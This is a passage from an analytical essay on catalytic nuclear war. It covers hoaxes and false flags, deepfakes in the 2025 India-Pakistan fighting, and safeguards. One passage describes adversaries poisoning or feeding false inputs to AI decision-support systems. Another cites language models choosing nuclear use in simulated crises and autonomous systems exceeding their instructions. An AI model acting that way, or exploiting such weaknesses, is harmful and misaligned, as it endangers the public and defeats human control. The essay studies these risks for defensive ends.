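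The two governments then argued publicly about the call. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn broke the story on 6 December. The next day Mukherjee accused Pakistan of leaking it and said he had spoken to Zardari only once, in May, according to The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted the call had come from a verified number at the Indian foreign ministry. The Washington Times (2008) called the circumstances unclear.

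A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant's hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant whom Pakistan had held since 2002 over the kidnapping and murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. Unnamed investigators told Dawn that Sheikh had phoned Zardari and the army chief, Ashfaq Parvez Kayani, from a jail in Hyderabad, in southern Pakistan, to heighten tensions between the two countries. According to domain-b's *26/11*, a retelling of Dawn's story, Sheikh illegally had mobile phones in his cell, and his wife kept him informed about the attacks.

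The identification of Sheikh depends on investigators whom Dawn did not name. domain-b reports that he used a SIM card registered in Britain, which seems inconsistent with Rehman's verified ministry number unless Sheikh could fake the number that the recipient saw. The Hindu, drawing on leaked American diplomatic cables, reported that India's foreign ministry may inadvertently have caused some of the confusion. It is also unclear how much of the alert was due to the call, since Pakistan had reason to expect an Indian strike after Mumbai even without it.

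If Dawn's account is right, Sheikh helped put a nuclear-armed country's air force on alert by telephone from prison. The crisis had already begun, and he only had to sound like a man whose threats Zardari had reason to expect. He used only his voice, long before deepfakes circulated during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. His failure to reach Rice suggests that a simple routine for checking callers could have stopped him in Islamabad as well. India and Pakistan had signed an agreement on nuclear weapons accidents in 2007, but it did not cover threatening calls.

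### Three other cases

In December 2016 a little-known website, AWD News, published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. The story attributed the threat to Moshe Yaalon, who had left that post in May. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry answered, also on Twitter, that the report was entirely false, and the exchange ended there. The site published many fabrications, and there is no good evidence that its operators wanted Pakistan and Israel to fight. But Asif had responded publicly to a forged threat without having anyone check who Israel's defence minister was.

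The other two cases concern computer networks. In February 1998, intruders exploited a known flaw in the Solaris operating system to enter unclassified American military computers, some of which handled logistics and administration. The American investigation was code-named "Solar Sunrise", and Baliga and colleagues use the intrusions as an example of mistaken suspicion. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called them the most organised and systematic attack on Pentagon networks up to then, and reportedly warned President Clinton that Iraq might be responsible. Before the end of the month, the FBI had searched the homes of two California teenagers, whose mentor was a young Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum. They hadn't tried to frame Iraq, but a catalyst planning the same intrusion could have chosen the same moment, when American forces were preparing to strike Iraq.

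Russian military intelligence planted false evidence in Olympic Destroyer, the program that disrupted Wi-Fi, ticketing and the website of the Winter Olympics during the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang in February 2018. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses and forged a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the files they produce. The forged record matched one from earlier malware by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that the record did not fit the program's code, which meant that someone had copied it to mislead them.

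Some analysts suspected North Korea, and others noticed similarities to Chinese malware. Within about two weeks, American officials told reporters that Russia was responsible. The US Justice Department indicted six Russian officers in 2020 for this and other attacks. Russia's likely motive was resentment at its exclusion from the Games over doping. The false evidence was plausibly meant to help Russia escape blame, and there is no sign that Russia wanted South Korea or the United States to attack North Korea.

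### Comparing the cases

| | 1998, Solar Sunrise | 2008, Mumbai call | 2016, AWD News | 2018, Olympic Destroyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone intend a war? | No | Possibly; the reported aim was to raise tensions | No evidence of it | No evidence of it |
| Did the deception reach a leader? | No deliberate deception, but the suspicion reached senior Pentagon officials and reportedly the president | Yes, Pakistan's president | Yes, Pakistan's defence minister | No sign that it misled one |
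| Was the wrong party blamed? | Iraq, at first | India, for the threat | Israel, for the threat | North Korea, by some analysts |
| Did forces move? | No military retaliation | Pakistan's air force went on alert | No | No |
| What ended it? | Investigators traced the intruders | Mukherjee's denial and American mediation | A public denial by Israel | Forensic work and intelligence |

The Mumbai call is the only case in which someone probably wanted to set two states against each other and the act led to a military response. But what is known about the caller's aim does not prove that the caller wanted a war, and neither state fired on the other.

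Both deceptions that reached a leader were forged threats, which are easier to clear up than forged attacks. A threat works only if its target knows who made it, so a government that has really made one seldom has a reason to deny it. This made India's denial in 2008 and Israel's in 2016 believable. But a government that has secretly attacked another has a strong reason to deny it, so investigators needed technical evidence to resolve the two computer cases.

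The governments also had time to find the truth. Pakistan's alert lasted about a day, and the two computer investigations took weeks. A government planning to launch on warning might have had only minutes. None of the four cases involved a faked missile attack or an unexplained nuclear explosion, so they are not direct evidence of how a government would behave in the situations that worried Burns and Kahn most.

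No catalytic nuclear war has occurred in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That is reassuring, but 77 years is a short time for judging a rare danger. With a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of going that long without such a war would be nearly half. With a constant risk of almost 4% a year, it would still be about one in twenty.

Four cases are also too few to show how often such deceptions succeed, and they are not a random sample. People know about the 2008 call and Olympic Destroyer because someone exposed them. If a third party has ever framed a state for a bombing or a computer attack without being caught, historians may still list the framed state as the attacker. Failed attempts can also go unreported, since an official who recognises a forged message and ignores it may never tell anyone outside the government.

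## Whether AI makes such deception easier

In 2017 the RAND Corporation held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. They had 16, 19 and 15 participants, mostly specialists in nuclear security or AI. Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, described three broad views among them:

- "Complacents" thought that nuclear war was too complex, and data about it too scarce, for AI to change much.
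- "Alarmists" thought that AI could upset the nuclear balance even if it worked poorly. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision.
- "Subversionists" thought that the effect would depend on how easily an adversary could trick the AI.

The Subversionists' worry matters most for decision support systems, which advise human decision-makers but do not act by themselves. An adversary could hack such a system to change its input data or its advice, corrupt the examples from which it learns, or leave the software alone and manipulate the information it assesses. Researchers had already made image-recognition programs misidentify pictures by altering them too slightly for a person to notice. Geist and Lohn thought such manipulation was possible in principle in nuclear matters, but expected it to be harder there, where an adversary might have to move real forces or issue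 a series of statements to mislead the system.

Geist and Lohn write about adversaries rather than third parties, and they never use the word "catalytic". In one of their examples, an adversary hides a real attack by finding a pattern of missile launches that the victim's AI will classify as safe. A third party trying to provoke a war needs the AI to make the opposite error and report an attack that nobody has launched. The same weaknesses might allow both errors, but other writers made the connection to catalytic war.

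The paper records what specialists expected in 2017. Participants disagreed about whether people would ever let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, and the younger ones found it easier to imagine. Armed forces have since come to rely on AI in conventional war. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American and Israeli forces used it to track and sort targets in the 2026 war with Iran, where the United States struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Forgery has also become much easier. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) observed that nearly any actor in a conflict could by then make realistic audio and video of its opponent's leaders.

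### Johnson's argument

Johnson explicitly linked AI to catalytic war in his 2021 article. He argued that a group seeking nuclear destruction might find it easier to provoke two nuclear states than to acquire a bomb. In his summary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he gives three main reasons: AI and related technologies make deception easier, governments have less time to decide, and they often struggle to attribute computer attacks.

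People under pressure rely on quick, intuitive judgments, and in a crisis they tend to see what they already expect. More data may not help if officials cannot tell what is reliable. They may then defer to a machine's assessment without understanding its limits, a tendency known as automation bias.

Johnson also describes a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which the catalyst strikes both states and each blames the other. This is the "double deception" that Burns described in 1959, carried out with newer tools. It has an advantage over framing one side, because each government would see the other's real preparations as confirmation of the forgery.

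Johnson concedes that an attack on early-warning satellites or radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups, but he predicts that AI will lower that barrier. His real examples are weaker evidence. Besides the 2016 AWD News story, he cites false alerts in 2014 about a chemical explosion in Louisiana and a 2017 video in which an American bomber seemed to have dropped a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. He calls the video a deepfake, but the other two needed no AI, and he reports no military response to any of them.

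He then offers three scenarios, which he labels as fictional:

| What Johnson imagines | What has really happened | What has no known precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A non-state group stages a computer attack on two nuclear rivals, and each blames the other | Russia planted false evidence against North Korea in Olympic Destroyer | One operation that deceives two nuclear powers at once and leads to a strike |
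| In a tense period, a third party spreads false reports online that one state is moving its mobile nuclear missiles, and the rival strikes first | False war footage circulated widely in the India-Pakistan fighting of 2025 | A nuclear power that attacks because of false reports online |
| A state hires hackers to leak a deepfake of a second state's commanders planning to attack a third, whose AI-assisted intelligence system takes it in | Deepfakes of military leaders circulated during and after the same fighting | A deepfake that passes through an intelligence service and starts a war |

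The hardest step in each scenario is the victim's decision to attack. In the second, the victim could look for the missiles with its own satellites. Finding them on the move would be weak evidence of a coming attack, because states also move mobile missiles to protect them. In the third, a government would have to start a war over one video, with no intercepted order or change in the rival's forces to support it. Johnson allows that his second scenario might end differently if software exposed the forgery or the accused state offered convincing assurances through diplomats.

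His more recent scenarios have no catalyst. Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines a Taiwanese patrol boat colliding with a Chinese unmanned vessel. AI systems on both sides classify the other's moves as hostile and recommend stronger responses, and within 48 hours the conflict escalates to a limited nuclear exchange, which would make it an inadvertent war. If AI made crises this unstable, a catalyst could start a war with only a small provocation, but an ordinary collision could start one just as easily.

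### The deepfakes of May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan from 7 to 10 May 2025 was a good test of the claim that AI makes it easier for a third party to provoke a conflict, since both states have nuclear weapons and convincing deepfakes had become easy to make.

The best-documented forgery, which appeared on 8 May, showed Pakistan's chief military spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two JF-17 fighter jets. Its makers combined footage of a real news conference with fabricated material. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets* (2025) traces the video's early spread to Indian social media accounts. Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video* records that the channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of the clip and that the Times of India reported the admission as fact. The channel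 later removed its video and the newspaper rewrote its story.

By the next afternoon, Chatterjee (2025) had found, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, that the voice was AI-generated and did not match the lips. But Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights campaigner, told reporters that the lip movements were "nearly perfect" (RNZ, 2025).

The video fooled professional journalists for hours, but it would have been little use to a catalyst. Pakistani commanders knew how many aircraft they had lost, and Indian commanders had their own records of the fighting. The forgery also gave neither government a reason to expect an attack.

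Another fake, an altered 2020 clip of Donald Trump, came closer to a provocation. In it, he seemed to accuse India of breaking the ceasefire with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) reports that it had more than 344,000 views on Facebook. It is unclear who made it or why.

Much of the false material did not require AI. DW's *Fake news spreading after India strikes Pakistan* (2025) describes a post that passed off old footage of missiles hitting Israel as an Indian attack on Pakistan. A third party that wanted to alarm the public could have done the same in 2015.

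The forgeries continued after the ceasefire. Dawn reported that Pakistani users shared a deepfake of India's army chief admitting the loss of six jets and 250 soldiers. Fact-checkers at BOOM later found a cluster of accounts, apparently based in Pakistan, that regularly published deepfakes and forged letters aimed at India. These campaigns seem to have come from supporters of each side who wanted it to look victorious. None of these reports shows a third party trying to widen the war, or a fake changing a military decision.

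The evidence is incomplete because governments keep their crisis intelligence secret. AI Frontiers' commentary asserts that deepfakes have misled the heads of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-made images and spread them online. That shows fakes can reach leaders, but sharing a false image is a much smaller step than ordering an attack because of it.

A catalyst can also approach officials directly. Baig, in *Deepfakes and nuclear weapons*, describes an impostor who imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, to try to get information from Rubio's counterparts. The man who telephoned Pakistan's president in 2008 had to do the impression himself, but a caller can now use a voice-cloning program. Officials can still expose an impostor by calling back on a known number, however good the imitation is.

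### How a forgery could affect a nuclear decision

Dumbacher (2025) explains in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* where fakes might enter a nuclear decision. If American sensors indicate an attack, officials try to confirm it. They may look at satellite data on foreign bases and recent statements by foreign leaders, and they also check social media and foreign news. Officers and political appointees then choose what to tell the president, who can legally order a nuclear strike without consulting anyone.

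A deepfake could therefore make an existing alarm look more credible. Dumbacher suggests that a leader who had watched one might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack. A catalyst would benefit most if the same forgery appeared in several places and officials counted each report as independent confirmation. But a video cannot produce missile tracks on radar, so a catalyst would also have to corrupt the sensors or release the video just as they malfunctioned.

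Dumbacher goes further and writes that AI can already deceive leaders into seeing a non-existent attack. Her examples do not establish this, because both were aimed at the public. In 2022 a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainians to lay down their weapons, and in 2023 a fake President Putin announced a full mobilisation.

She also fears that AI could misread warning data even when no one is trying to deceive it. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer used to trusting an AI system might have believed the report. A war that began this way would be accidental, though a catalyst could try to cause the same error. Designers would also struggle to train such a system because nobody has data from a real nuclear exchange. They would have to use missile tests, records of objects in space and invented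 examples.

It is hard to tell how far governments have gone in bringing AI into nuclear command and control. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to do so. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes AI's role in the national security of nuclear-armed states as "still-nascent". AI Frontiers' commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of them for nuclear decisions.

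These accounts can all be true, since AI can influence a nuclear decision without anyone buying it for that purpose. A program that sorts satellite images for analysts may shape what a president hears hours later. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produces some intelligence with AI and, according to Dumbacher, labels it as such. There is much less public evidence that any government lets AI judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

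AI might help a catalyst more by making governments afraid to wait. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that AI-guided hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, could leave governments less than ten minutes to decide, instead of 15 to 30. But short warnings are not new. Geist and Lohn's calculations assume that some submarine-launched missiles arrive in ten minutes.

Those calculations concern mobile missiles, which many states rely on to survive a first strike. Geist and Lohn asked whether AI could help an attacker find and destroy them. Even a fast submarine-launched strike would need about three large warheads for each launcher, because the launcher could move while the missiles were in flight. But a government that merely fears a rival's AI can track its missiles has a reason to launch on warning again, and this helps a catalyst even if the catalyst has forged nothing.

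### Human control and the detection of forgeries

An AI Frontiers commentary makes the main opposing case, in response to a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It argues that no leader would let a model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because elected leaders would face public outrage and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch.

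A possible exception is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* describes as apparently designed to launch the remaining Soviet missiles automatically after a nuclear attack. Geist and Lohn believe that Moscow rejected the fully automatic version and kept a human in the process. Either way, the system was meant for use after nuclear weapons had already hit the country, so a fake video alone could not have set it off.

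The argument about launch authority is persuasive, but it doesn't address this kind of deception. A catalyst tries to deceive whoever makes the decision, usually a human leader. According to the same commentary, AI does make people more likely to start a nuclear war, partly by adding to misperception.

AI could also protect leaders from deception. Better analysis of satellite images could help a government show within minutes that a report of missile movements is false. Geist and Lohn thought AI might make early warning more reliable and prevent false alarms like the one in 1983. They expected the greatest danger just after governments adopt a new capability, when those governments don't yet understand its faults.

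Officials who see forged videos every week are less likely to act on one, which makes it harder for a third party to provoke a conflict. But they may also doubt a genuine video in which the accused leader denies the accusation. Governments therefore need a way to deliver a denial that the other side can authenticate.

### What the proposed safeguards would stop

Independent sensors are the most direct protection against a forged attack, since a catalyst would have to corrupt several at once. Dumbacher proposes keeping AI out of early warning and having human operators report incoming missiles. She would also allow only verified, unaltered data into the conference calls in which officials discuss an attack. These rules would stop a viral video from counting as confirmation. Johnson suggests that governments could use social media as an independent check on their own assessments, but this would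 give a forger another way to deceive them.

CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* proposes that any AI used in nuclear or crisis decisions should first pass tests for hallucination and for a bias towards escalation. Such tests would help against the AI's own errors but would do less against deliberate deception, since, as Geist and Lohn point out, testers would have to imagine every trick an adversary might invent.

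Longer decision times would defeat the widest range of deceptions. Kimball wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. Dumbacher suggests setting aside time for intelligence officers to validate the information behind a launch decision, and argues that the United States can take that time because it has a second-strike force. But extra hours would do little against a false flag that takes investigators months to uncover.

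Human control over nuclear launches would prevent a forgery from triggering one automatically. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kimball considers this principle necessary but insufficient because states have not agreed on what it means. He proposes automatic "firebreaks" to block any AI action that could lead to nuclear escalation. Neither safeguard would help if a leader believed the forgery.

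Two security experts, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, have considered how an AI system might itself provoke a conflict. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), they fear that an autonomous system might attack a nuclear command network and leave the victim minutes to decide whether the rival government had ordered the attack. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been taken over by someone else. Only a takeover could make this a catalytic war, and only if whoever took control wanted the two states to fight. Sisson would let only humans start such attacks, and Jiang wants a hotline so that a government can explain what its system has done.

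Washington and Beijing have agreed to something similar. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a planned memorandum on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as a plan (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding, with no means of verification or enforcement (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

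A working channel would be most useful against forged threats and fake videos, which a prompt denial can clear up, as in 2008 and 2016. But it works only if someone answers, and existing lines between the United States and China have a poor record, according to Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. One requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Chinese officials did not answer American calls after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001, and in February 2023 they refused American calls about a balloon over the United States. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University quoted by AsiaOne, says Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.
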